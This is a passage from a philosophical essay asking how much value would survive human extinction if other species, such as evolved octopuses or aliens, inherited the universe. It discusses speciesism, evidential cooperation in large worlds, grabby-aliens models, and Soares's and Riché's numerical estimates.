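Stopping the Baby-Eaters by force would raise another problem, because the adults are moral patients too. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a similar conflict in AI development. We should avoid both creating systems whose goals make them a threat to humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. They argue that these two dangers interact, and that avoiding both would be extremely challenging if we create systems that merit such consideration. Keeping a dangerous agent from power may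 require confining it or altering its mind, which would seriously wrong many moral patients. The humans in the novella would have to do something similar to the Baby-Eaters to save the children.

### Why partial overlap can be dangerous

Species that share more of our values may create better futures on average. But Soares points out that an alien who shares some of our concerns is also more likely to push the things we care about to an extreme that could be bad. He thinks the best and worst futures that non-humans could make would probably both come from conscious aliens.

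A species with no interest in suffering would cause it only where it was useful or where nobody bothered to prevent it. Cruelty takes more understanding, because a sadist has to know that his victim can feel, and has to care about its feelings enough to want it to suffer. Humans show that evolution can produce sentient creatures who are sometimes sadistic.

A species could do great harm without being sadistic. Many humans believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, but most of us also believe in mercy and proportion. Suppose another species evolved the belief in punishment but not the limits on it. With advanced medicine, it could keep offenders alive and in pain for a million years and think justice required this. We would prefer a future full of paperclips to this one, even though the species shares a value with us that a paperclip maximiser lacks.

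Whether overlap with our values is good on balance depends on how often it goes wrong and how badly. Suppose a species with nothing in common with us always leaves a future worth 0, while a species with partial overlap leaves one worth 0.3 four times in five and one worth −0.5 one time in five. The average with overlap is 0.24 − 0.1, or 0.14, which is better than no overlap. If the bad future is worth −2 instead, the average falls to −0.16, which is worse than no overlap. People who give extra weight to suffering are more likely to use a number like −2.

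Soares guesses that overlap improves the average, and he expects sentient sadists to be fairly rare. His guess seems reasonable for species that had to cooperate to build anything, since general cruelty would have made that difficult. The same reasoning is much less reassuring about cruelty to outsiders, because members of a group can cooperate closely with each other and still be cruel to everyone else.

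### Are the two questions linked?

One of gjm's reasons for linking welfare and shared values was that motivation like ours makes recognisable feelings and familiar goals both more likely.

This is plausible, and it affects what we should expect even if it doesn't change how common feelings and kindred goals are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that of 100 alien civilisations, 25 can feel and 65 have kindred goals. The table compares what happens if the two traits are unrelated and if they tend to occur together.

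| | Unrelated | Tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling, kindred goals | 16 | 22 |
| Feeling, worthless goals | 9 | 3 |
| Unfeeling, kindred goals | 49 | 43 |
| Unfeeling, worthless goals | 26 | 32 |

If a future is worth much only when its rulers are sentient and have goals similar to ours, the link between the two traits raises the average value by more than a third, because 22 civilisations qualify instead of 16. It also leaves fewer mixed cases, which are what make the original distinction so important.

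But the link between shared feelings and shared values may be weak. Feelings make things attractive or repellent to a creature, and evolution can attach them to almost anything. Wilson's imaginary termites love darkness as warmly as we love sunlight. A species might feel the same joy, dread and grief as we do, but about pebbles. It is more likely to share our fear of injury and attachment to offspring, since those feelings would have helped keep its ancestors alive.

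The other reason gjm gave was that we may care more about creatures who share our values. This is surely correct as psychology, and his internalised game theory explains it well, but it is much harder to defend as a moral principle. A newborn baby shares none of our considered values, yet we don't think its pain matters less, and a burglar's toothache doesn't hurt less because he disagrees with us about property.

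If humans are extinct, the octopuses can't do anything for us, whatever they value, so reciprocity wouldn't justify the principle. One could instead appeal to what they would have done if they had met us, which is closer to the golden rule. Christiano finds that rule very compelling, and not only because people who help each other do better. He wants to relieve the suffering of people who have little to offer him, largely because he would have wanted them to do the same if their situations were reversed, and he has similar intuitions about aliens.

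One reader asked whether Christiano was counting the same intuition twice. We might value kindness to aliens for its own sake, or as a policy we would want civilisations in general to follow. Someone who gives both reasons full weight could end up too generous. Christiano replied that he had the intuition before he clearly separated the two reasons, and that if one turned out to explain the intuition, the intuition would be weaker evidence for the other. gjm's suggestion carries a similar risk. If octopuses share our love of music, we may already have counted their music as part of what makes their future good. Giving extra weight to the musicians' welfare because they love music would count it again.

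It is easier to accept the narrower principle that what somebody enjoys can affect how good the enjoyment is. If so, the pleasure a Baby-Eater takes in a meal might add nothing to the value of the world, or even make it worse. Hedonists will deny this, but many other people believe it about human sadists. The principle discounts a pleasure only because of its object, so it gives us no reason to discount the Baby-Eater's headaches or its pleasure in a well-made argument. Soares says that he would feel goodwill even towards ant-people who longed to murder him and lay eggs in his corpse, and this doesn't seem to be a mistake.

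### When getting what you want is good for you

On a desire theory of welfare, the two questions are more closely related. A species in control of the universe usually gets what it wants, so its goals affect its welfare directly. Barnett observes that for a utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences, it shouldn't matter much whether an agent is conscious.

In the model, heaps that the pebble-heapers want are no longer part of "everything else". Building them counts as spending resources on the heapers' own lives, so *s* rises from 0.01 to nearly 1. A future that looked almost worthless could be very good for its inhabitants. Versions of the theory that require awareness or emotion change the result less, because they exclude heaps that nobody notices or cares about.

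Desire theory still doesn't make every successful species a good successor, because the desires of third parties also count. Baby-Eater infants presumably want very much not to die, and they far outnumber the adults. A commenter under Christiano's essay raised a problem for the theory by asking whether we would value an agent whose goal was to suffer as much as possible. On the simplest version of the theory, such an agent is better off the worse it feels, and most people will take that as a reason to reject this version.

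Welfare also depends on how much each satisfied desire is worth. Suppose that ten billion heapers all want as many heaps as possible. A second galaxy of heaps gives them more of what they want, but it seems unlikely to make their lives twice as good. The same galaxy could have supported trillions of other creatures with desires of their own, many of them easy to satisfy. The heapers would give up their stones to create those creatures only if they cared about satisfying desires other than their own.

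## Is preferring a human future a prejudice?

Suppose that the octopuses who inherit the Earth enjoy their lives, look after their hatchlings, and have art, music and science. The commenter imagined octopuses much like these, but thought their civilisation would contain nothing of value because no humans would be left to value it.

If he means that things have value only while someone who values them is around, then our absence would cancel what is bad about an octopus civilisation along with everything good about it. Oddly, it wouldn't be bad for one intelligent octopus to torture another a million years after the last human dies. But we can object to that torture now, just as people who write wills care about what happens after their deaths.

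He might accept that. He regards other animals as close to worthless as moral subjects, and he doesn't see why their ability to feel pleasure and pain would change that. But then the octopus future is worthless to him because he cares very little about octopuses, however much they resemble us, and not because it lacks humans.

### Four human futures

gjm replied by describing four futures in which humans survive but change more and more:

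1. Humans continue for millions of years, much as they are now.
2. They evolve gradually, but always resemble us somewhat and keep something like our values.
3. At some point they copy their minds into computers and live there.
4. Later they return to physical bodies, which have differently designed organs and a newly invented genetic material instead of DNA.

The people at the end of this series have no biological connection to us, but gjm cares about them anyway. If the octopuses resemble us as closely as those people do, ancestry can't explain why the octopuses matter less. A chain of causes would still lead from us to those people but not to the octopuses. gjm can see how someone might care a great deal about that. He doesn't, and he knows of no argument that would change anyone's mind about it.

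The commenter doubted that imaginary cases like these reveal what we really value. He thought they might only prompt plausible answers that we would later take back. He judged a future by how closely it matched his present values, so he would value humanity less the further it drifted from them, and he wouldn't want people to move into computers. The redesigned organs didn't bother him in themselves. If someone replaced his liver and kidneys with equally good organs while he slept, he might never notice. He would ask whether he could live in a given future and find it wonderful, or whether it would seem alien and bizarre.

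Anyone who replies this way concedes a good deal to gjm. If resemblance is what counts, being human doesn't matter in itself, and an octopus civilisation could resemble us more than some human ones do. Someone asked the commenter why an octopus who was an artist, a scientist and an author would still matter less than a human stranger. He answered that such an octopus would just be a human in a funny suit, and that we could learn nothing from the example. But his own example had given the octopuses art, music and science. He may be right that real octopuses would never evolve to be like this, but that gives us no reason to dismiss them if they did.

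Hanson's objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* suggests that judging futures by how closely they match our present values also counts against our own descendants. The commenter thought humans would stay closer to his values because they start closer. But on the random-walk model of reflection, the starting point hardly matters after enough time.

Whether you would enjoy living in a future is a poor test of whether that future is any good. A medieval monk might find modern London noisy, godless and unbearable, but we wouldn't conclude from this that the lives of its nine million residents are worth nothing.

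### Which side are you on?

The philosopher Bernard Williams made a better case for siding with humans in *The Human Prejudice*, a posthumous 2006 essay. He thought we could justify caring more about humans without finding anything special about them, such as their intelligence. When someone asks why you pulled a stranger out of a river, "he's a human being" is a perfectly good answer. Racists, by contrast, rarely offer "he's white" as a reason by itself. They usually add false claims about the character or abilities of other races.

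Williams also denies that favouring humans means believing that humans are important to the universe. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. Humans are important to humans, and that is enough to explain our preference.

Williams then imagines that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens come to Earth. They study our history and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until they remove us. Some humans might examine the aliens' reasoning and agree. He thinks the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

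Most of us would probably side with the humans, but the aliens in the example plan to get rid of people who are alive and want to stay alive. The octopuses take nothing from anyone if humans have already died out. You can object to burglars who kill a family and move into their house without believing that nobody could ever live well there again.

Our urge to resist may also come from situations unlike this one. An online commenter, discussing a similar example about an alien fleet, argued that we evolved to fight back because a group known to do so deters attackers. In a single encounter that nobody can deter, our instinct to resist is little evidence of which outcome is better. Someone replied that if the aliens can predict whether we would resist, our readiness to do so could stop them from coming. That is a good reason to be disposed to resist, but it doesn't show that the aliens would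 run the planet badly.

Peter Singer calls a bias towards one's own species *speciesism*, a word coined by the British psychologist Richard Ryder. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer argues that we should give equal consideration to equal interests, whoever has them. In his view, if a human and an octopus are in equally bad pain, the human's pain doesn't matter more just because it is human. Singer objected to Williams's closing question because people have used it before, in wars and in racial and religious conflicts, to silence anyone who asked whether their own side was in the right.

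The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues in *The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings* (2009) that belonging to our species can't be what gives a being its moral status. He thinks capacities such as acting for reasons are better candidates, and a non-human being could have them.

Williams could answer that we don't call parents prejudiced for favouring their own children. But parents have a relationship with their children, and none of us has one with a human born a million years from now, who will be as much a stranger to us as any octopus. If the case for partiality depends on shared lives and mutual care, it supports favouring the people around us much more than favouring our species forever.

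Singer's principle is to give equal weight to equal interests, and preferring a future with friendship to one full of pebble heaps need not violate it. You could count a pebble-sorter's headache exactly as you count your own and still think it would be a waste to fill a galaxy with pebble heaps. The charge of speciesism therefore applies to people who discount the octopuses' welfare, but not necessarily to those who would prefer a future shaped by other goals.

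### Reasons to want humanity to survive

One can also want humanity to survive without thinking that humans matter more than anyone else. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how you would react if you learned that everyone had become infertile, but that everyone now alive would live out their natural lives. Scheffler thinks most people would be devastated, and that many activities would start to seem pointless. Few researchers, for example, would begin work on a cancer treatment that might take sixty years. He concludes that much of what we do seems worthwhile to us partly because we assume other people will live after us.

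Learning that an octopus civilisation will arise in ten million years would probably not help much. The cancer researcher works for human patients. A composer might take some comfort in the thought that octopuses could find her scores, but the octopuses would study them as we study cave paintings, without belonging to the tradition that produced them. So an octopus future, however good, can't satisfy some of the reasons people alive today have to care about a human future.

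Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, apart from the welfare of individual humans. His reasons include our capacities for language, rational thought, morality, art and science. This explains why human extinction could be bad even if, as person-affecting views hold, creating happy people isn't good in itself. But Frick's reasons apply equally to any species with those capacities, including the octopuses in our example. Someone who accepts his argument should think the octopuses' civilisation would add something valuable to the universe.

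Something could still be lost if octopuses as valuable as we are replaced us. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), argued that we have reason to preserve particular valuable things, not just the total amount of value. If Welsh died out, an equally rich new language wouldn't make up for the loss, and people who loved Welsh would be right to mourn it. Similarly, someone might want humanity in particular to continue while agreeing that the octopuses are just as valuable.

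### A human value that isn't about humans

Yudkowsky and Soares neither favour humans simply for being human nor stay strictly neutral between species. Yudkowsky describes growing up with science fiction in which the villains enslave aliens for not looking human and the heroes know that a mind needn't be like ours to be valuable. He still agrees that a mind can be valuable whatever it looks like or is made of, but he no longer believes that every kind of mind, left to itself, will produce something worth having.

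Caring about all kinds of minds may itself be a human value, but we can still use it to judge species by what they would do with the future. A civilisation of gentle, curious octopuses would be better than a human empire built on slavery, and pebble-sorters who wanted only to make heaps of pebbles would be worse than either. This ranking favours some goals over others, but it gives no extra weight to being human.

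A value can come from humans without being about humans, which is one reply to the objection that humans are still judging everyone else by human tastes. My wish that nobody should starve is in my head, but it is about other people's hunger. Concern for octopuses can likewise come from humans and still be about octopuses.

But pebble-sorters could say something similar. One of them might think herself open-minded because she admires correct heaps of every size and colour, whoever built them. She still wouldn't value a universe full of music with no heaps in it. Our own openness may have similar gaps that we don't notice.

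We might not be open to a future without art. An essay hosted by LJUDMILA, a Slovenian association, discusses whether an observer with no special attachment to humans could regret a world without people because it would probably lack art. It also discusses whether the superintelligent AI systems that succeeded us might find art worthwhile by their own standards. The objection wouldn't apply to octopuses who made art, but a species might have no art and still be full of joy. One online commenter thought it shouldn't matter whether we would recognise the source of the joy as art, since we don't think less of people who prefer genre novels to great literature. Another replied that joy only points to what is good, such as learning, play and friendship, and that filling the universe with joy alone would be like filling it with pointing fingers. How much an impartial observer would miss our art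 depends on which commenter is right.

### What they want as well as how they feel

We might also owe another species' values some weight because somebody holds them, even if we don't approve of them. The golden rule that Christiano finds compelling supports this. If we were the weaker species, we wouldn't be satisfied with rulers who kept us comfortable but scrapped everything we were trying to do. So if we follow the rule, we should care whether the octopuses succeed in their projects, not just whether they are content.

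In a 2023 exchange, Christiano and Soares disagreed about how much people care what weaker creatures, such as cows, want. Christiano thinks most people care at least slightly and would try to help such creatures in ways the creatures themselves wouldn't find crazy. He guesses that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of whatever weak agents happened to exist. A millionth of the reachable universe would be about 20,000 galaxies.

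Soares said he might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same money could instead help the fish develop into creatures who understood friendship and satisfy their preferences then. He guessed that humans who met young aliens would rather teach them friendship than grant their wishes. Granting wishes can also go badly wrong. For example, many teenagers have silly philosophies, and some would commit to one forever if they had the power.

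A third participant asked why we couldn't leave the aliens alone if we were worried about ruining their lives. He also thought that caring about aliens could include caring about how they would want to change their minds. Considering those wishes seems the better way to respect them, because Soares's young aliens might, on reflection, have wanted nothing to do with friendship. Another participant suspected that on reflection he would see no reason to favour the minds that happen to exist over better ones that could exist instead. Christiano doubted that humanity as a whole would give up nearly all of its kindness to existing creatures through such reflection.

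The golden rule gives conflicting answers when a species' aims have victims. If we were adult Baby-Eaters, we would want other species to let us eat our young, but if we were the young, we would want someone to stop it. The rule gives the right answer only if we imagine ourselves in everyone's position, including that of the powerless.

One of Barnett's critics gave a different reason for accepting another species' values. He argued that aliens are in roughly the same position as we are, so we should be fine with swapping places. Natural selection shaped both species, neither chose its starting values, and each would prefer to be in control. A principle that every species should insist on its own values couldn't settle conflicts between them. He also said he gives less weight to the values of his that seem to depend most on accidents of evolution.

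It is hard to know where such discounting would stop. We might happily give less weight to our taste for sugar, but our love for our children also depends on the accident that we descend from animals that raised a few young with great care. If we discounted every value that could easily have been different, we might be left with only some interest in pleasure and a dislike of pain.

A fair swap also seems to require that the other species would do the same for us. Christiano took Yudkowsky to believe that aliens are unlikely to be kind, perhaps with a probability of around 5%, because human kindness had so many separate causes. Christiano argued that having many causes instead makes kindness in other species more likely. If ten unrelated accidents each made humans a little kinder, other species probably had their own accidents with similar effects, and the totals would tend to be similar.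 One die can easily show a 1 or a 6, but the total of ten dice usually falls between 25 and 45. This argument works only if the effects of the accidents add up. If kindness to outsiders needs several conditions together, as Soares suggested, a species that lacks one of them may have no such kindness.

### Cooperating with civilisations we will never meet

There is also a self-interested argument for giving weight to alien values, called *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL). The researcher Caspar Oesterheld introduced it in 2017 under another name. Suppose the universe is so large that it contains many distant civilisations, some of which reason about cooperation much as we do. We can't affect or contact them. But if we decide to help civilisations with different values, our decision is evidence that others who reason the same way will decide to do the same.

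Imagine that humans and some distant octopuses each control a galaxy. Each species could use all its resources for its own aims, and would value the result at 10. Or it could give up 2 of that value to produce something in its own galaxy that the other species would value at 6. For example, the octopuses might want vast underwater sculptures to exist somewhere in the universe, even if no octopus ever sees them. If both species help, each ends up with 8 + 6 = 14 instead of 10.

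Our helping doesn't cause the octopuses to help, but it can raise the probability we assign to their helping. We should expect to gain from helping if it raises that probability by more than a third, because a third of 6 is 2, the amount we give up. In this example, the increase acts as a weight on the octopuses' values. If it is one half, the 6 we provide them counts as 3 for us, which is more than the 2 we give up. If it is only a tenth, the 6 counts as 0.6, and we should keep our resources.

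*Implications of ECL*, a draft that calls its claims speculative, applies the argument to other humans, evolved aliens, and AI systems with goals their makers didn't intend. It says it would be surprising if ECL gave arbitrary alien values more than half the weight of our own. The right weight is uncertain, largely because it's unclear how much one decision reveals about another when the people making them want different things. Among humans who care about the far future, some mainly want to create good things and others mainly want to prevent suffering. The draft guesses that a member of one group should give the other's values at least a tenth of the weight of their own.

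The argument affects how hard we should work to avoid extinction. If we treated extinction as slightly less bad because aliens would use some of the space we left behind, that would be evidence that distant aliens think the same way about their own extinction. Some of those aliens might then leave room for neighbours whose values are like ours. *Implications of ECL* treats this as a minor adjustment, not a reason to stop worrying about extinction.

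Many people will reject ECL from the start. Some philosophers think we should choose actions only for what they cause, and our choices cause nothing in galaxies we can't reach. The argument also has little force for someone who doesn't care what happens there. Even if it succeeds, it gives us a reason to act as though alien values had some worth, in return for others doing the same with ours, but it doesn't make the sculptures any better in themselves.

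### Counting the octopuses or asking them

Caring about another species and taking account of its values can lead to different decisions. The philosopher Adrià Moret's 2023 proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at illustrates the difference. In its standard form, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would have such an AI consult only humans alive now. Animals would count only as far as those humans would care about them after reflection.

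Moret compares consulting only humans to consulting only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the system. The men might care about women as much as about themselves, but women shouldn't have to rely on that. He thinks animals have even less reason to rely on human reflection, since people tend to care most about those who resemble them and already make farm animals suffer enormously for small pleasures. If humans settled space without caring enough about animals, they might also spread wildlife, and its suffering, to other planets. He therefore proposes *Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which would directly take into account the interests of all sentient beings.

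A species of happy pebble-sorters would be moral patients under both proposals, but their values would count as inputs only if the system consulted them as well as humans. Under CEV, they would get whatever humans on reflection wanted for them, which might be long and comfortable lives with very few pebbles. If the system also consulted the pebble-sorters, their love of correct heaps would help determine what it did, even if no human saw the point of heaps.

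Consulting everyone protects the weak better than consulting only the powerful. If only the adult Baby-Eaters had a say, the eating would continue, but if the infants were consulted too, their wishes could outweigh the adults'. However, consulting everyone also gives a say to beings whose values we might not want to promote at all, such as sadists. To keep them from doing harm, we would need rules for combining everyone's wishes, and somebody would have to choose those rules.

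It is also unclear what some beings would want if they knew more. Soares asks what it would mean to satisfy a baby's preferences, and whether that would involve making it grow up. An octopus hatchling is a harder case. To work out what it would think about the future of the galaxy, we would first have to imagine it with a very different mind, and there are many we could choose. We can be far more confident that it wants to avoid pain. It may be better to protect the welfare of such creatures than to guess at their views.

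Moret says his reasons could be outweighed, and that it isn't clear whether people should try to put his proposal into practice. His comparison is still useful in reverse. Suppose the octopuses control the future and consult only octopuses, while a few humans survive on an island. We would think this unfair to the humans, even if the octopuses were fond of them. If so, we can't easily defend a rule of consulting only humans.

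### Preferring ours without dismissing theirs

Loyalty may justify preferring a human future, but it doesn't justify calling the alternative worthless. Few people would blame a father who saves his own daughter from drowning before he saves a stranger's. But if his daughter has already drowned, his love for her gives him no reason to let the other child die. At gjm's switch, humans are gone whichever setting we choose, so loyalty to humanity gives us no reason to prefer an empty planet to the octopuses.

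Partiality toward humans can lower the value someone places on a non-human future without reducing it to zero. Suppose that an octopus future is worth 0.5 by an impartial standard, where a good human future is worth 1. Someone who gives non-humans a tenth of the weight of humans would value it at 0.05. They would prefer a 6% chance of a good human future, and otherwise nothing, to a guaranteed octopus future. Even with such extreme loyalty, they would still think the octopus future was better than nothing. To value it at zero, they would have to give the octopuses no weight, and that is more than loyalty, just as a father who gave other people's children no weight would be more than merely devoted.

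Yudkowsky's claim that a future without human morals would be almost worthless doesn't depend on loyalty to humans. If such a future lacked discoveries and anyone to enjoy them, even an impartial judge who shared his values would find it almost worthless. But if the octopuses do have those things, their future wouldn't be almost worthless just because they aren't human.

Someone can also favour a human future without ranking it above the octopuses'. The post *unpicking extinction* argues that human extinction is less obviously bad than people assume, and that how bad it is depends partly on what we leave behind, when it happens and how the last generations live and die. It still concludes that we should normally try to delay extinction, because it is irreversible and keeping our options open is valuable. Surviving humans could later decide to make room for another intelligent species, but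 an octopus civilisation probably couldn't bring us back.

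## How much of the value of a human future would be kept?

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought that killing the last 1% would make a bigger difference than killing the first 99%, because it would also prevent everything humans might have gone on to do. In 2022 the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok pointed out that this reasoning assumes we are alone in the universe. If we found intelligent aliens nearby and thought their lives mattered too, we could expect someone to make use of the galaxy whether or not humans survived. Killing the last 1% would still be terrible for the people who died, but the long-run future would lose much less value.

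Another writer replied the same week that Tabarrok had assumed the aliens would turn stars and planets into good lives as efficiently as we would. They might be much better at it, or much worse. So we need two numbers to work out how much value would survive us:

Share kept = (share of our resources that others would use) × (good they would do with each unit, compared with humans)

If another species used 80% of the resources we would have used, and did half as much good with each unit, its future would have 40% of the value of ours. Human extinction would then reduce the value of the long-run future by 60%.

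Losing even a small percentage of the future could be enormously bad. One respondent to Tabarrok argued that an advanced civilisation could soon do vastly more good in our solar system alone than humans now do on Earth each year. So Parfit's ranking could be right even if aliens would eventually take nearly everything else.

### Would anyone else use the resources?

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how common expanding civilisations are from how early humans appeared. The estimate relies on *hard steps*, evolutionary changes so improbable that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may be one. If a civilisation needs *n* hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within a time *T* grows roughly as *T* to the power *n*. With a power of six, the paper's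 middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to complete them all.

Many small stars will shine for far longer than the Sun. If their planets are habitable, nearly all civilisations should arise long after ours, so our early arrival is puzzling. Hanson's team explains it by supposing that some civilisations, which they call *grabby*, spread quickly, visibly change the regions they control, and stop new civilisations from arising there. Once grabby civilisations have filled the universe, no others can arise, so a civilisation like ours has to appear before then. In their model, we don't see grabby civilisations because they travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, and their light reaches a place only shortly before they do.

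"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness" estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. If this is right, aliens would eventually take most of what humans left unused. The human future would also be smaller than people often assume, since even 30 million galaxies is about 0.15% of the 20 billion within reach.

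Biologists and geologists have since challenged the hard-steps assumption. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose a model with no hard steps. On this kind of view, humans appeared late in Earth's history because the planet took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the older idea, partly on the grounds that the simplest explanation for why we see no aliens is that intelligence hardly ever evolves. Giving up hard steps would remove much of the puzzle that grabby aliens are supposed to solve, but it wouldn't make aliens less likely, and there could be more of them if intelligence evolves more easily than Hanson's team assumes.

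One can also accept hard steps and still doubt the conclusion. If grabby civilisations fill the universe for billions of years, most observers who ever live will belong to one. We don't belong to one, and we live much earlier than those observers will, which looks like evidence against the model. Hanson's team avoids this result by comparing us only with civilisations at the time they arise, but this may not be the right comparison.

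In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) calculates, without assuming hard steps, how quickly self-copying machines, or anything else that spreads between galaxies and leaves no room for observers like us, would fill the universe. At a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now if such an expansion had started in only one in a million galaxies. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. So either these expansions are extremely rare, or they are already common and we live in one of the gaps they haven't reached. Which we should believe depends on how to reason from our own existence, which philosophers haven't settled.

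Not seeing aliens is weaker evidence that they are absent if they wouldn't change much that we could see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machines could expand without the galaxy-sized engineering projects astronomers look for. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) argues that we are probably not alone in the observable universe, though we may be alone in our galaxy. That argument relies on treating the existence of humans as evidence about how often civilisations arise, an assumption that is open to dispute.

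It is reasonable to think either that others might well take most of our share or that nobody would. But whoever occupies a galaxy may not do anything good with it. Kipping's waves, for instance, could consist entirely of machines that only copy themselves.

### Soares's guesses about a random alien species

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares imagines that a random alien species turns up tomorrow, takes over the part of the universe we could have reached, and shapes it according to its own goals. The aliens have superintelligent AI that does what the aliens want. His odds for the outcomes, from strong utopia to weak dystopia, are 1:1:40:20:25:5, which correspond to the percentages below.

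| Outcome | What Soares means by it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 1% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | 1% |
| Pretty good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 43% |
| Conscious meh | Less than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 22% |
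| Unconscious meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience | 27% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 5% |

He puts the chance of strong dystopia, an outcome about as bad as physics allows, below 0.5%. He warns that all these figures are rough, unstable and off the cuff. He calls them "ass numbers" and published them only because words like "unlikely" would be even less informative.

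On these odds, the aliens' future has almost an even chance of being at least as good as a universe full of fairly happy people. Its average value depends on how much better a utopia is than a "pretty good" outcome. Soares doesn't put numbers on this, so the table below compares two invented scales. A pretty good future has a thousandth of the value of a strong utopia on the steep scale and two fifths on the gentle scale.

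| Outcome | Worth on the steep scale | Adds to the average | Worth on the gentle scale | Adds to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 1 | 0.0109 | 1 | 0.011 |
| Weak utopia | 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.8 | 0.009 |
| Pretty good | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.4 | 0.174 |
| Conscious meh | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| Unconscious meh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak dystopia | −0.001 | −0.0001 | −0.4 | −0.022 |
| **Average** | | **about 0.012** | | **about 0.19** |

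On the steep scale, about 97% of the expected value comes from the two utopias, although together they have only a 2% chance. If Soares had given each a 2% chance instead of 1%, the expected value would have almost doubled, and nobody can tell those two probabilities apart by intuition. On the gentle scale, the utopias contribute only a tenth of the expected value, so errors of that size matter much less.

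The bad outcomes could matter just as much. "Weak dystopia" covers everything from slightly worse than nothing to almost as bad as possible. If the typical weak dystopia were worth −0.23 on the steep scale, it would cancel everything good in the table. Someone who gives extra weight to suffering could easily reach that figure and conclude that a random alien future is worse than an empty one. Soares, however, thinks the average alien future is a lot better than an empty universe, and he expects futures worse than an empty one to be fairly rare.

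The share of value kept also depends on how good the human future would be. Soares gave humans who keep control of their future but never build superintelligent AI about a 14% chance of strong utopia and a 68% chance of weak utopia. With those odds, the human future has an average value of about 0.21 on the steep scale and 0.70 on the gentle one, and the aliens would keep about 6% of that value on the steep scale and 28% on the gentle one. Soares expects that humans would almost certainly reach strong utopia if they had superintelligent AI that did what they ideally wanted. Compared with that future, the aliens would keep only about 1% of the value on the steep scale and 19% on the gentle one.

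These figures apply only if the aliens stay in control of their technology. Soares makes a wild guess that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with AI that doesn't share their goals, and he expects such AI to produce little or no value. For a species that has yet to face that danger, the averages fall by about a third.

### Could others keep three quarters of the value?

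In a 2025 series of posts, the researcher Maxime Riché reached a much higher figure. He estimated that other civilisations would recover about 84% of the resources humans would have used, and assumed that they would do 90% as much good with each unit. Multiplying these gives about 76%, which he rounds to 75%. If he is right, the long-run value lost through human extinction would be only a quarter of what most people who worry about it assume.

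The 84% depends on the kind of evidential reasoning behind ECL, in which you treat your decision as evidence about what others like you will do, so it isn't a forecast. Riché uses a cautious version that counts only exact copies of us, who might exist in distant regions if the universe is big enough. A crowded universe gets more weight in the decision than an almost empty one because it contains more of these copies.

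Suppose that two universes are equally likely. The empty one has a single copy of humanity, and nobody would recover its resources. The crowded one has 100 copies, but each can reach only a tenth as much before it meets its neighbours, who would recover all of it. If we ignore the number of copies, the expected amount at stake is 1 part in the empty universe and 0.1 in the crowded one, so others would recover 0.1 out of 1.1, or 9%. If we count every copy, while keeping the facts about aliens the same, the crowded universe has 10 parts at stake, and others would recover 10 out of 11, or 91%.

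Riché says that he took his best guess from a model by Tristan Cook, and that a more conservative model by Lukas Finnveden gives 64%. Without the evidential step, others would recover at most about 50% on Cook's model and 1% on Finnveden's. The next table shows how much value would be kept in each case if others did 90%, 10% or 1% as much good as humans with the same resources.

| Share of resources recovered | Others do 0.9 as much good | Others do 0.1 as much good | Others do 0.01 as much good |
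|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 76% | 8.4% | 0.84% |
| 64% | 58% | 6.4% | 0.64% |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Across the top row, the share of value lost to extinction rises from 24% to about 92% and then 99%. So someone could fully accept Riché's reasoning about resources and still conclude, using Soares's odds and the steep scale above, that extinction would destroy nearly all the value.

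Recovered resources may also be worth less because aliens would take a long time to arrive. Soares, drawing heavily on Hanson, expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light years away, so the trip here would take them more than 100 million years. Meanwhile, stars would burn their fuel and the expansion of the universe would carry more galaxies out of reach. Riché accepts that this could lower his estimate but leaves it out of the calculation.

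An astrobiologist who commented on the series thought the exercise was too speculative to guide decisions about money. He cares about all sentient beings but wouldn't count on aliens being conscious without meeting them and testing them with a perfect theory of consciousness. He added that humanity could have an enormous number of descendants even if it never left the solar system, so there is plenty to protect without guessing about other galaxies. Another reader replied that being unsure about aliens doesn't justify treating their contribution as zero. That seems right, but the uncertainty doesn't support a figure of 75% either.

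### A typical species can be a poor substitute

The 90% figure is the weaker part of Riché's estimate. His case for it begins with the *mediocrity principle*. If we have no evidence that humanity is unusual among civilisations that reach the stars, we should expect it to do about as much good as the others.

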